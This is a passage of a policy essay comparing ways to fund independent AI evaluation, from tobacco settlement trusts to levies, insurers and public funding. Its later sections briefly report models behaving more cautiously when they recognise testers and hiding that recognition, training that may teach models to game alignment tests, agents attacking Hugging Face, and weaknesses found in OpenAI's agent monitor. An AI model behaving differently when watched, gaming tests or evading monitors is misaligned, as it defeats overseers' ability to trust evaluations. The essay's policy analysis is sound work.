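The states could not divert the foundation's money in this way, because it never passed through their budgets. An AI levy could likewise go directly to the evaluation fund instead of the treasury. However, direct payment did not protect the foundation from the 99.05 per cent condition, so a fund also needs a secure source of income.

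### Oklahoma's endowment

Oklahoma protected its settlement money more firmly than other states. In 2000 its voters approved a constitutional amendment creating the Tobacco Settlement Endowment Trust, which now receives three-quarters of the state's settlement payments. The trust funds health programmes and research, and may spend only its investment earnings. Legislators can't redirect the money through an ordinary budget vote. In 2020 they asked voters to send most of the payments to Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes, but voters refused.

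This protects the trust from a bad budget year and from companies that lobby legislators, and it gives the trust an income even if cigarette sales collapse. But the savings take time to produce a large income. If an AI fund saved $75 million of a $100 million levy each year and could spend 4 per cent of its savings, the first year's contribution would provide only $3 million a year for evaluations, although the fund could spend the other $25 million immediately. Saving a smaller share for the first few years would let the fund hire more evaluators at the start, while still building up protection over time.

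A constitution is also hard to amend when the fund's original purpose goes out of date. An endowment tied to the AI systems of 2026 might be funding the wrong tests by 2040. Legislators could protect the money while letting the fund's board decide which systems and dangers to study.

### Philip Morris International's foundation

In 2017 Philip Morris International, which sells Marlboro cigarettes outside the United States, pledged about $1 billion over 12 years to a new Foundation for a Smoke-Free World. No court or legislature required the pledge. The foundation's first president, Derek Yach, was a former World Health Organization official who had worked on the international treaty on tobacco control.

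The foundation's rules barred the company from influencing research, staff or publications. Yach argued that these rules made the foundation independent, and that smokers needed more help than governments and charities had paid for. His argument deserves some weight, since American states were spending so little of their tobacco revenue on helping people quit.

The WHO refused to work with the foundation and urged governments to do the same. Researchers who examined its founding documents thought the promised protection had gaps. They also pointed out that the foundation's aims suited its donor, Philip Morris International, which was investing heavily in heated tobacco and other alternatives to cigarettes. The foundation supported research into such products as a way of reducing harm, so the company had little need to interfere.

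Philip Morris International later reduced its yearly payments. In 2023 the company and the foundation ended their agreement with a final payment of $122.5 million, and in 2024 the foundation changed its name to Global Action to End Smoking and said it would no longer take money from the tobacco industry. The organisation is freer now that the company has no further payments to withhold. But it will depend on the company's money until it finds other donors, and people who refused to work with it before the name change may still not trust it.

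This is a warning for AI companies that want to set up evaluation funds with their own money. Good rules about publication won't persuade sceptics if the company also chose the fund's purpose and first leaders. Paying the full amount upfront to a board that somebody else chose would be more convincing than a yearly pledge.

### Canada's 2025 settlement

In March 2025 an Ontario court approved a C$32.5 billion settlement between three tobacco companies, Canada's provinces and territories, and smokers who had fallen ill. One of the three companies was Philip Morris International's Canadian subsidiary. About C$1 billion is for a new foundation to improve the diagnosis and treatment of diseases caused by tobacco. Health charities had also wanted money for reducing smoking.

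A foundation devoted to better treatment may do a great deal of good for people who are already ill, but it threatens cigarette sales much less than the truth campaign did. The companies do not need a ban on vilification if the foundation's purpose gives it little reason to criticise them.

A settlement with AI developers could similarly pay for training workers or treating people harmed by chatbots, but not for testing the developers' own models. Officials who wanted independent evaluation would have to insist on it when writing the fund's purpose, before negotiating the amount.

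## Proposed levies and pooled funds for AI evaluation

No government has yet made AI developers pay into an evaluation fund, but since July 2025 several writers have described how one could work. Most of them want somebody other than the developer to choose the evaluator. They disagree about whether developers should have to pay, and there are serious arguments for having insurers or taxpayers pay instead.

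### A share of AI capital spending

*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes that the leading developers put 0.05 per cent of their capital spending on general-purpose AI into a common fund, which would choose and pay the assessors. Its model is TÜV, the German system of safety inspection. After a fatal steam boiler explosion at a brewery in 1865, more than 20 business owners founded an association to inspect and insure boilers. That association became the first TÜV.

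Boiler owners had a good reason to join associations that paid for inspections, because an explosion could destroy their businesses. An AI developer may bear little of the harm its model causes, so it has less reason to join a similar association.

Koivula and Tlaie estimate the contribution at about $10 million to $50 million, since the top companies' capital spending ranges from $19 billion to $100 billion. The sums are

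0.0005 × $19 billion = $9.5 million

0.0005 × $100 billion = $50 million

The arithmetic is correct for a single company, but it doesn't give the size of the fund. Five companies would pay a total of $47.5 million a year at the bottom of the range and $250 million at the top.

But this estimate is probably too high, because the $19 billion and $100 billion are the companies' total capital spending, and the charge would cover only spending related to general-purpose AI. A company that spent half of its $100 billion on warehouses would owe $25 million. Someone would also have to decide how much of a data centre counts if it runs both AI models and ordinary websites.

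An advantage of a fixed percentage is that nobody has to negotiate the total each year. The fund would grow as developers built more and shrink if they stopped.

An independent non-profit would run the fund, with advice from industry and civil society. This could ease the competition law concerns that can arise when rivals pool money. One precedent is the AI Safety Fund of the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers. The non-profit Meridian Institute initially ran that fund. Assessors would need experience in red-teaming and good security of their own, and would have to rotate after a set period with one developer. They would also have a protected channel for reporting interference, and companies that retaliated would face sanctions.

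The plan is weakest at the first step, the duty to pay, because no law would require developers to join and a company facing sanctions could leave. Koivula and Tlaie suggest that the Frontier Model Forum bring the founding members together and provide the initial funding, and that insurance discounts and stronger liability laws give companies a reason to pay in the long run. The Forum could get the fund started quickly, but the developers' association would then influence its founding terms. One British gambling company gave only £7 to the charity set up to receive the industry's contributions, although that industry also had an association.

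### Opting in to a federal clearinghouse

In the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh propose a federal body that would accredit and oversee private AI auditors and assign them to developers. Fees from developers that opt in would fund the system.

An audit firm would first have to meet minimum standards to be accredited. The clearinghouse would then act as a neutral intermediary between the firm and the developer. Garcia and Siegel Singh also want reliable funding for new audit firms. This would make neutral assignment more useful, because a clearinghouse with only two qualified firms has little choice about which one to assign.

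They favour private auditors partly because they expect federal agencies to become less independent. They cite the Supreme Court cases *Loper Bright*, which ended courts' deference to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law, and *Slaughter*, which concerned the president's power to dismiss the leaders of independent agencies. If politicians can now influence agencies more easily, it makes sense to keep the testing outside government.

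But the clearinghouse would be a federal body, so the same argument applies to it. An administration that disliked an auditor's report could press the clearinghouse to withdraw the firm's accreditation or stop giving it work. Choosing auditors by random draw would make assignments harder to steer, and a right of appeal to a court would help a firm that lost its accreditation.

The opt-in fee is a bigger weakness because, as with the voluntary first stage of Hassabis's proposal, the developers with the worst models have the most reason to stay out. This might change once most developers have joined, because customers would start to ask why the others had not.

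Governments could speed this up by requiring audits when they buy AI. Brundage and colleagues want them to do so, with particularly strong requirements in areas such as health and defence. A developer that wanted to sell to a military or a public hospital would then have to opt in, but a company that sold only to the public could still refuse.

### A compulsory fund with five accounts

Kalkar and colleagues reject voluntary payment. They argue that independent evaluation now depends on the goodwill of a few companies, and that the voluntary White House accord risks cheapening it. They want a law that makes companies pay into a pooled fund, and they describe in more detail than anyone else how the fund would spend the money:

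1. A designation body licenses verifiers for particular kinds of work. A licence to test AI tutors in classrooms would not cover tests for cyberattacks.
2. A fund administrator collects the fees. It belongs to the same organisation as the designation body but has separate governance. A publicly accountable body approves its budget and fees, as the SEC does for the PCAOB.
3. Verifiers bid for an evaluation by submitting a plan that states the question, the version of the system, the methods and the evidence they need. A committee with fixed terms first rejects the bids that are technically inadequate, then compares the prices of the rest.
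4. The developer may object to the chosen verifier only if it can document a conflict of interest or a lack of qualifications.
5. The administrator pays the verifier at agreed milestones, such as completing data collection, delivering evidence that others can inspect, and submitting the final assessment.

A verifier would earn no more for a favourable result, and no more for finding extra faults.

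The administrator would divide the fund into five accounts:

- **Core verification** pays for the evaluations themselves.
- **A protected reserve** pays for repeat studies, retesting and responses to incidents.
- **Shared methods and new entrants** covers open grants for training, reusable tests and checks on evaluators' skill.
- **Public reporting** pays for publishing combined findings from many evaluations.
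- **Administration and oversight** covers security, appeals, financial audits and running the fund.

Kalkar and colleagues don't suggest how much should go into each account, but they note that leading developers each release a model about every two months. At that rate, five developers would release about 30 models a year. If a $100 million fund put 60 per cent of its money into core verification (a share chosen only for illustration), it could spend $2 million on each release.

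The charge would depend on the complexity of the assessment, the access needed and any material changes to a model, which makes it closer to a user fee than a levy. This is fairer than charging a developer with one simple product as much as a developer with ten complicated ones. However, a developer could save money by describing a major update as a minor one, so the designation body should decide which changes are material.

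Payment by milestone could also give a developer some power over the verifier. Suppose a contract pays $900,000 in three equal installments, and the developer withholds the data needed for the first milestone. The verifier has already hired staff but has received nothing. Kalkar and colleagues would let an arbitration authority make a binding decision on access. They would also count "insufficient evidence" as a valid finding, so a verifier could finish its report and collect its fee even if the developer never cooperated.

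To be paid, the verifier must also have followed its approved plan. Applying this condition strictly would discourage it from pursuing something unexpected, but Kalkar and colleagues allow changes if the verifier documents and justifies them. They also want reports to separate planned tests from exploratory ones.

The plan's main weakness is how little it would publish. The full report would go to the developer and the designation body, and to a regulator or court where necessary. The public would get a formal statement of the result, its scope and its limitations, along with anonymous findings combined from many evaluations. This would prevent developers from suppressing bad results, but outside researchers could not check the evidence behind the published ones. The AI Evaluator Forum's conditions would let outsiders see more.

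Kalkar and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has settled how much secrecy proprietary information needs and that many of the necessary institutions don't exist yet. They would introduce requirements gradually as evaluation methods improve. Meanwhile, a legislature could create the fund and the designation body, and have courts settle disputes until it sets up an arbitration authority.

All four researchers belong to the Independent AI Evaluation Foundation, so they have an interest in a larger and better-funded evaluation field. They want verifiers to study everyday harms and the use of AI in other industries as well as catastrophic risks, which would create much more work. Their interest is no reason to dismiss the design, but the body that approves the budget should get advice on how much testing is needed from people who would not be paid to do it.

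### Keeping industry money away from the standards

Council on Foreign Relations experts Vinh Nguyen, Elham Tabassi and Kat Duffy propose letting developers pay for some parts of evaluation but not others. Only non-industry money would fund the safety specifications. Developers could fund the shared testing equipment through MLCommons, an engineering organisation that runs AI benchmarks. Institutions with a record of serving the public would do the evaluations. Nguyen and colleagues suggest combining RAND's experience of classified research with the civil rights expertise of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a non-profit.

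Some proposals would also tie funding to access. A developer would promise both in one agreement lasting several years, and the access would cover models it uses only internally. During a three-year agreement, for example, it could not keep paying while quietly shutting evaluators out of its newest model. This would work well against a developer that wanted to look cooperative. But a developer willing to break the whole agreement could withdraw the money and the access together, which would leave the evaluators worse off than losing either alone.

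The three experts' proposal covers secrecy more fully than the others. An organisation with early access to every leading developer's models would be an attractive target for spies, and some of its findings could help an enemy. The experts therefore propose unclassified ratings, confidential findings for the developer, and classified details of dangerous capabilities. They want these categories settled before the first classified finding, because officials tend to classify more and more when the limits are unclear. The public would still have to trust a rating without seeing the evidence for it.

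The hardest part is finding a neutral source of money for the specifications, and the experts do not name one. Even RAND's neutrality would need checking because of its link to Coefficient Giving. However, the cost could be small enough for a government to pay without a levy. For example, ten specialists at $400,000 each (invented figures) would cost $4 million a year. Allied governments could share the cost, and the experts already want to reserve seats for them.

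### How little evidence there is

Brundage and colleagues consider several alternatives to having AI companies pay for their own evaluations. Insurers could pay, a regulator could run a pool, an industry body or independent organisation could administer a levy, or businesses that use AI in risky or regulated work could contribute. These models could also be combined. Brundage and colleagues think payment by insurers or regulators deserves particular attention, because both should care more about an accurate report than a satisfied client. But they call the empirical evidence limited and recommend none of the models.

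The Gujarat experiment does not fill the gap, since it changed the payer, the method of assignment and the checks together.

Having customers pay is attractive because a hospital that relies on a model wants to know about its faults. But each hospital would prefer to let another one pay, since a single report could serve them all. Customers would therefore need to form a buying group, or a law would have to make them contribute. Such a law would impose a levy on users instead of developers.

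In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues wanted progress on alternatives by the end of the year. By December there were more detailed proposals, but developers and donors were still paying the evaluators, and nobody had tried a pooled fund for AI. A trial could start without a national law. A few developers and charities could pay into a small pool, have an administrator assign half of the evaluations at random, and compare the results with those of evaluators that the developers chose.

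### Insurers as payers

An insurer that covers a developer's liability loses money when the developer's model harms someone, so it has a reason to pay for a careful evaluation before it sets the premium. Brundage and colleagues call insurers natural candidates to hire auditors for this reason. The collapse of Washington Mutual offers some support, since the FDIC, whose insurance fund was at risk, judged the bank more harshly than the bank's fee-funded supervisor did.

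If insurance could fund evaluation, no levy would be necessary. Developers would pay through their premiums, and safer developers would pay less, unlike under a levy based on revenue or capital spending. An insurer that hired lenient evaluators would eventually pay more in claims.

How much an insurer spends on testing depends on how much of the harm it must cover. Suppose a test costs $1 million and the policy pays out at most $500 million. If the test led to changes that cut the chance of a $200 million claim by one percentage point, it would save the insurer

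0.01 × $200 million = $2 million

on average, so the test would be worth buying. Now suppose that another test at the same price would cut the chance of a $50 billion disaster by 0.1 percentage points. It would be worth $50 million to society, but because of the policy limit it would save the insurer only

0.001 × $500 million = $0.5 million

Insurers could pay readily for tests of common, moderate harms but underfund tests of the catastrophic harms that worry many AI evaluators most.

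Insurers may also refuse to cover AI at all, and some have asked governments for permission to exclude AI risks from their policies. Brundage and colleagues want governments to decide these requests quickly, and to require frontier companies to hold insurance that explicitly covers AI risks when they sell to the state. Koivula and Tlaie accept that the global scale of the possible damage makes AI much harder to insure than cars, and conclude that insurance will need strong liability laws to work. Without such laws, a developer may owe its victims little and so need little insurance.

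Insurers also have little reason to share their reports, because knowing which models are dangerous gives them an advantage over rivals. A law could require publication, but then an insurer might let its rivals pay for the testing. Two of Brundage's co-authors are from the AI Underwriting Company, an insurance business, though the paper states that authorship does not mean agreement with every claim.

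### Private regulators that developers hire

The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, have proposed regulatory markets, in which governments would require developers to buy regulatory services from private regulators. The government would license the regulators and set the outcomes it wanted, and the regulators would compete to find good ways of achieving them.

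Fathom, a non-profit policy organisation, has promoted a version of this idea. Its *Designing Trustworthy Public-Private Verification Frameworks for AI Governance* describes licensed verifiers that check whether products meet the government's requirements. Developers might take part because certification gives them a market advantage, more legal certainty or protection from lawsuits. Fathom's *Independent Oversight Marketplace for AI* presents the approach as an alternative to the argument over whether the federal government or the states should regulate AI.

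The case for this approach rests on knowledge and speed. A legislature can decide how much risk it will accept, but it can't easily write a good test for a model that nobody has built yet. Competing specialists might develop better tests than a single fund would, and one verifier's bad method would not hold back the whole field, as a bad standard method approved by a fund could. Developers would also pay for their own oversight, so the government would not have to collect a levy.

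The weak step is assignment, because the developer chooses its regulator. The proposal addresses this through government licensing, which lets officials revoke the licence of a regulator they find too lenient. But without back-checks, the government could take years to notice leniency, as it could with California's licensed verifiers, and paying specialists to do these checks would remove some of the saving.

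If a certificate protects a developer from lawsuits, the developer has more reason to look for an easy certificate, and its insurer has less reason to pay for a strict evaluation. Kalkar and colleagues report that a federal draft bill, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, would protect licensed verifiers from lawsuits except for wilful misconduct. A verifier that carelessly missed a serious fault would owe the victims nothing. Limiting the protection to harms that the verifier tested for would give both developers and verifiers more reason to be careful.

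### Paying with taxes

A government could also pay evaluators itself. The US Commerce Department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) favoured more federal support for independent auditing and red-teaming in *Fund and Facilitate Growth of the Accountability Ecosystem* (2024). Respondents to its consultation had warned of too few qualified evaluators, too little money, and auditors captured by the companies that hired them.

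Britain's AI Security Institute shows that a government can afford to fund AI evaluation. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues put its annual funding at £66 million and its technical staff at more than 100. That funding is more than the largest payment a single company would make under Koivula and Tlaie's formula. The institute's American equivalent had far fewer resources.

To address the problem of government pay, the Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda* proposes a government-funded research centre that would not operate as an ordinary government office. It would evaluate models, develop measurement methods, and compete with industry for staff. The plan's close ties to one administration's programme could help it win money now, but would make it an easy target for the next administration.

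Tech Policy Press' *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* suggests that governments redirect money from existing technology subsidies to fund AI evaluation and combine it with philanthropy, so that no single funder has too much influence. This would avoid a new tax, but the companies that now receive the subsidies would fight to keep them.

Tax funding leaves developers no payment to withhold or fee to negotiate. Renewal is the weakest step, because legislators can cut the budget every year and governments may not want bad news about an industry they are promoting. Long contracts with outside evaluators would give some protection, but a government could still let them expire without replacing them.

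Public funding does not ensure that evaluation results are published. Brundage and colleagues found that governments seldom published their assessments of AI models and revealed little when they did. The British institute shared more than most but still published only a limited amount. A law that funded public evaluation would therefore need a rule on publication.

### The proposals compared

In the table, a dash marks a point that a proposal's main recommendations leave open.

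| Proposal | Who must pay? | Who sets the budget? | Who assigns the evaluator? | Who can publish? | What protects renewal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Koivula and Tlaie | Nobody; leading developers volunteer | Fixed percentage of AI capital spending | The fund | — | The formula, while developers stay |
| Federation of American Scientists clearinghouse | Developers that opt in | — | The clearinghouse | — | — |
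| Kalkar and colleagues | Developers and, later, businesses that use AI | Publicly accountable body approves it | Allocation committee | Public gets a summary; full report stays restricted | Legal duty to pay, and reserves |
| Council on Foreign Relations | Non-industry funders for specifications; developers for testing equipment | — | — | Public gets unclassified ratings | Multiyear payments tied to access |
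| Insurers | Developers, through premiums | Each insurer | The insurer | Insurer and developer, by contract | Developers' need for cover |
| Licensed private regulators | Each developer, for its own regulator | Developer and regulator agree a price | The developer | Depends on the licence | Legal duty to hire a regulator |
| Public funding | Taxpayers | Legislature | Public body | Public body, if the government allows it | Legislature's next vote |

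Most of these plans cover payment more thoroughly than publication. That is a serious gap, because a developer that can't choose its evaluator may still benefit if outsiders can't read the report. None of the proposals gives the evaluator a clear right to publish everything except dangerous or genuinely confidential details.

Only Kalkar and colleagues combine a legal duty to pay into a pool with the assignment of evaluators by someone other than the developer. Their plan also needs the most legislation. Koivula and Tlaie's fund could start as soon as a few companies agreed, and a legislature could make payment compulsory later, provided the founding companies had no right to block the change.

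A new Illinois law may force a decision on some of these questions. According to Kalkar and colleagues, it requires large frontier developers to undergo an independent audit of catastrophic risks every year from 2028, by auditors who are competent and "financially independent" of frontier companies. If "financially independent" means only that auditors may not own shares in a developer, developers can keep hiring their own auditors. If it also bars auditors from relying on developers' fees, the state will need another way to pay for the audits before the first ones begin.

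## How AI differs from the industries compared

A compulsory fund like the one Kalkar and colleagues describe would borrow most of its rules from older industries, but some of those rules would work less well for AI. The fund would depend on a few companies that also hold most of the evidence, and its tests would be hard to repeat. These companies, many of them based abroad, would also compete with the fund for specialists.

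### A handful of payers

Thousands of companies pay for the PCAOB, so losing one would barely affect its budget. An AI fund might have only four developers paying into it. Suppose it spends $100 million a year, and they contribute $40 million, $30 million, $20 million and $10 million (invented figures).

If the fund is voluntary and the largest of the four developers leaves, the fund loses 40 per cent of its income. If a law fixes the total and that developer collapses, the other three must make up the difference. With so few payers, each remaining bill rises by two-thirds, and the smallest developer's goes from $10 million to nearly $17 million.

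A merger between the two largest developers might not reduce the fund's income, but one company would then supply 70 per cent of it. If the law capped any payer's share at half, the merged company would owe $50 million instead of $70 million. The two small developers would have to pay the $20 million difference on top of their existing $30 million.

A developer can also contest its bill. Even if it keeps paying while it sues, the fund may later have to return the money. If the largest developer disputed half its bill for three years and won, the fund would owe it $60 million. Letting the fund repay this through lower future bills would avoid a sudden shortfall.

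How large a reserve the fund needs depends on the largest payer's share, the time it would take to replace the money, and how far ahead payers have already paid:

reserve = share × annual spending × (years to replace the money − years paid in advance)

If replacing the largest developer's money took 18 months, the fund would need

0.4 × $100 million × 1.5 = $60 million

If every developer paid a year in advance, it would need only

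0.4 × $100 million × 0.5 = $20 million

A surcharge of 10 per cent on every bill would build the smaller reserve in two years and the larger one in six. Donors could also provide the reserve at the start as a one-off gift, which would leave them with nothing to withhold later. METR's *Updates* page reports that METR alone raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026.

This reserve covers the loss of one company. It would not last through a slump that hit every developer at once, which is more likely in a young industry whose members sell similar products.

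Like AI, gambling was highly concentrated, with four operators giving 94 per cent of the donations to GambleAware in 2023/24. A compulsory levy still took away their choice of how much to give and to whom, and it would do the same for AI developers. A levy protects less against lobbying, because a developer that pays 40 per cent of it gains a lot from a lower rate even if it lobbies alone.

### Who controls the evidence

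METR's November assessment of Anthropic shows how much a developer can control without paying the evaluator. METR took no payment, although it used free tokens from Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company for eleven weeks. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and the use of AI.

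One group concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They were very uncertain, and would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times the old rate. They guessed that AI caused about 80 per cent of the acceleration.

Readers can't check much of this. Anthropic redacted key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress (improvements in training methods), and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Midway through the work, it also dropped a planned check of how it split its computing power between capabilities and safety. Bot Mutiny reports that METR acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. Levy funding would not have prevented the redactions, kept the planned check in place or removed the risk to METR's access.

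Anthropic argues that some of its information could help malicious actors and that some is commercially sensitive. The argument has particular force here, because publishing what makes AI research faster could speed up other developers, and that would worsen the trend METR was measuring. The trouble is that Anthropic decides what counts as sensitive, as EconoTimes reports. Amodei has promised not to redact a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law, nevertheless expects redactions to be "a political and commercial question, not a technical one", as Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*

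A British parliamentary committee asked Anthropic about the redactions on 27 November. A week later the company refused to give the committee the unredacted report or the missing information. In its reply, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (White, 2026), Anthropic accepts that withholding this material makes it hard for others to verify METR's work, and calls this a trade-off that it continues to assess.

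METR's access did let it correct the public record. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up research significantly, but by less than a factor of two. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, explains that the central estimate in the private version was just below two. Anthropic considered that estimate more likely too high than too low, but also thought it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private report's indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

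The public statement wasn't false, since 1.97 is less than 2, but it hid how uncertain the estimate was and how close it was to 2. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe. It also considered it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed its own early-warning threshold.

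In May, METR (2026) had also criticised Anthropic's February risk report, finding that its evidence did not adequately support the conclusion that the risk of catastrophe from automated research was very low. Among other problems, Anthropic had counted one missing survey answer as a "no". METR still agreed with the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests. So an evaluator can publicly criticise the company that controls its access, at least while the company tolerates it.

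Overseers in other industries have had more control over their evidence. A drug company must give the FDA its data before it can sell a medicine, and in Gujarat the back-checkers could measure emissions at the factory themselves. The Health Effects Institute's analysts got the disputed records from Harvard and the American Cancer Society, not from the vehicle makers. Separating payers from researchers does less to protect AI evaluation because the AI companies that pay also hold the records. The closest precedent is gambling research, where operators ignored or refused most requests for data, and this dependence on companies for data is an even greater problem in AI.

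Under Kalkar and colleagues' plan, a developer that objected to a request for information would have to propose an alternative before the dispute went to arbitration. They take the idea from the Digital Services Act, which lets platforms offer researchers other data that serve the same purpose. Evaluators could read the most sensitive records in a secure environment that restricts copying. The arbitrator could also rule on redactions, so the developer would no longer judge its own claims of secrecy.

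The right of access has to cover whoever holds the information. Kalkar and colleagues cite a Michigan case in which the state's auditor could not get complete and timely data about an unemployment agency's algorithm. The agency depended on an outside software company for the data.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators also learn from a developer's employees, who may worry about what they are allowed to share. On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". Chan (2026) reports both sides' accounts in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*.

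OpenAI said an investigation found that the three had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information. The company denied dismissing them over safety concerns or for speaking out, but gave no further details.

Korbak said he was told he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate its agents' attack on Hugging Face. He said that talking to METR was his job and that nobody explained what he had done wrong. Balesni had been working with other companies on preserving the ability to monitor AI systems. The researchers wrote in their letter that he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. Balesni believes the company fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

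The two accounts don't entirely contradict each other, because an employee whose job includes talking to an evaluator could still share something that company rules forbid. Without knowing what the researchers shared, outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI enforced a reasonable rule or used one as a pretext.

The effect on other employees could be similar either way. The three researchers feared that the company's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. Employees who have watched colleagues lose their jobs may also be more cautious in interviews with evaluators, and METR's assessment of Anthropic relied partly on interviews.

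A law could reduce this risk by treating anything an employee tells an assigned evaluator as an authorised disclosure and requiring the evaluator to keep it confidential. A developer could still dismiss someone for leaking the same material to a competitor. If the developer dismissed an employee over contact with an evaluator, it would have to show the arbitrator which rule the employee had broken.

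### Tests that are hard to repeat

Back-checks worked in Gujarat because a second team could return about ten days later and measure the same pollutant in the same place. Such checks are harder to do on AI models, for several reasons.

A chatbot may answer the same question differently each time, so two honest evaluators can get different results, but more attempts largely solve this problem. If a harmful request succeeds 5 per cent of the time and each evaluator tries it 100 times, chance alone would put their results more than about 6 percentage points apart one time in 20. With 2,000 attempts each, that margin shrinks to about 1.4 points, so a fund could investigate smaller differences.

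The model may also have changed by the time the second team arrives. Kalkar and colleagues want each finding to apply only to the version tested, with a new assessment after an update. But the fund would need the old version to check the first evaluator's work, so developers should have to preserve it, along with the harness, the software that lets a model use tools and carry out tasks. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, told a conference that a better harness could let a weaker model outperform a stronger one, according to EconoTimes. She added that reproducing a test may require the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves.

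Preserving old versions doesn't make the results timely. METR published its review of the risk from Anthropic's mid-July models 16 weeks later. At the usual pace of one release every two months, a leading developer would have replaced its newest model by then.

A harder problem is that models may behave differently when they recognise a tester. In August 2026, Transluce gave models the same tasks while varying who appeared to be asking. Krywko reports that the effects were small on average, but that models gave more cautious answers, with longer and more critical reasoning, to people who seemed to work for AI companies. Older models sometimes revealed in their written reasoning that they had recognised the person, but newer ones don't, so the change in behaviour is harder to spot.

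The case for back-checks is weaker in AI, because a model that behaves well for one evaluator may do the same for the next. Agreement between the two evaluators would show that both reported honestly, but not that the model is safe. Maurice Chiodo, a mathematician who has audited about 30 AI companies, wants evaluators to sample a model's behaviour when it hasn't detected that it is being watched. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, objects that sampling ordinary use doesn't reveal new problems before they happen. A fund would need to pay for both sampling and deliberate tests, since the tests can explore situations that users have not yet created.

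Evaluators can also disagree honestly about what the data mean. METR's main estimate from Anthropic's benchmark scores was that progress had become 1.9 times as fast (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable choices in the analysis gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from every developer gave 1.4. If a fund paid a bonus for agreeing with a second team, as Gujarat's reform did, evaluators would have a reason to choose the method they expected the other team to use.

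Nobody knows how to measure some properties of AI models correctly. Developers publish scores on alignment tests, but Cotra points out that training may have just taught the models to do well on those tests. Repeating a test would confirm the score but not show whether the model is trustworthy.

| Part of an evaluation | Can a second team check it today? |
|---|---|
| Calculations and handling of data | Yes, with access to the data |
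| Scores on a fixed test | Yes, with the same model version, harness and enough attempts |
| A particular fault | Yes, by trying to reproduce it |
| How thoroughly the evaluator searched | Partly, by planting faults for it to find |
| Behaviour when the model suspects no test | Partly, from records of ordinary use |
| Judgements about future risk | No, although it can give a second opinion |

A fund could start with the first three, which would already be useful. For example, a METR employee and a Redwood Research employee found weaknesses in the system OpenAI uses to monitor its agents. OpenAI says it has fixed those that affected the working system, but METR has not verified this, according to Bot Mutiny. A second team could check by repeating the same attacks.

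### Pay, shares and cooling-off periods

AI developers can offer staff shares as well as a salary, but a fund can only offer cash. Suppose a developer pays a specialist $300,000 a year plus $500,000 in shares (invented figures). A fund that matched the salary could still lose people over the shares. Matching the shares in cash for 100 specialists would cost $50 million a year, half the budget of a $100 million fund. The fund would have to rely partly on people who prefer independent work or want to publish what they find.

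Evaluators hired from AI developers may still own shares in their former employers. If an evaluator owns $2 million of these shares and a harsh report lowers the price by 5 per cent, the evaluator loses $100,000. Barring evaluators from assessing their former employers is not enough, because bad news about a competitor could raise the value of their shares. Anyone who examines frontier developers should therefore have to sell their shares in all of them first. That may be difficult if a company's shares don't trade publicly, and some good candidates will refuse to sell.

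People in this field change jobs often. Kalkar and colleagues describe a small pool of qualified evaluators that overlaps heavily with developers' staff and contractors. METR disclosed that one member of the team that assessed Anthropic had discussed a job with the company and turned down an offer. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work.

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report on California's frontier AI law, provides another example of this movement. By the time it was published, six of its 18 writers and advisers had taken new jobs, including one at Anthropic, one at OpenAI and two at Coefficient Giving. These are policy specialists, so the figures don't show how often evaluators change jobs, but the two groups have some of the same potential employers.

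A cooling-off period temporarily bars evaluators from examining a former employer or joining a company they have examined. How much it shrinks the workforce depends on how widely the ban applies. In a hypothetical field of 300 specialists, 60 arrive from developers each year. Barring these newcomers from all evaluations for a year would remove a fifth of the workforce. Barring them only from evaluating their former employer for that year would remove the equivalent of 12 people, or 4 per cent, if five developers each received the same amount of testing.

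An unpaid ban on joining a developer they had recently examined could make evaluation an unattractive career for specialists. If 30 specialists a year wanted to make such a move, paying each $300,000 to wait a year would cost $9 million. A $100 million fund could afford that, but it would also lose their work for the year.

The evidence from banking only modestly supports such spending. Agarwal and colleagues found no sign that state examiners went easier on banks that might later hire them, but they did find that departments short of money and skilled staff were more lenient. However, a bank examiner had thousands of possible employers, while an AI evaluator who offends one of five developers may lose a fifth of the best-paid jobs in the field.

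The narrow ban seems worth its drawbacks for newcomers, and so does a paid wait for those who led a recent evaluation. Evaluators should also have to tell the fund as soon as they begin job talks, so that it can reassign them. A longer ban would keep out the people who know best where a developer's tests are weak. Chiodo thinks an audit team needs expertise to match every role in the development team.

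Cooling-off periods don't stop evaluators from becoming friends with the staff of the companies they evaluate. Chiodo worries that auditors who have a desk at the company and go to its Friday drinks will find it hard to criticise their hosts, and Edwards calls embedding "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to the examiners who work inside banks. Rotating them would help, and so would recruiting from a wider pool. Kalkar and colleagues suggest giving evaluators skills tests like those used in forensic laboratories, which would let people from outside the usual circles show their ability.

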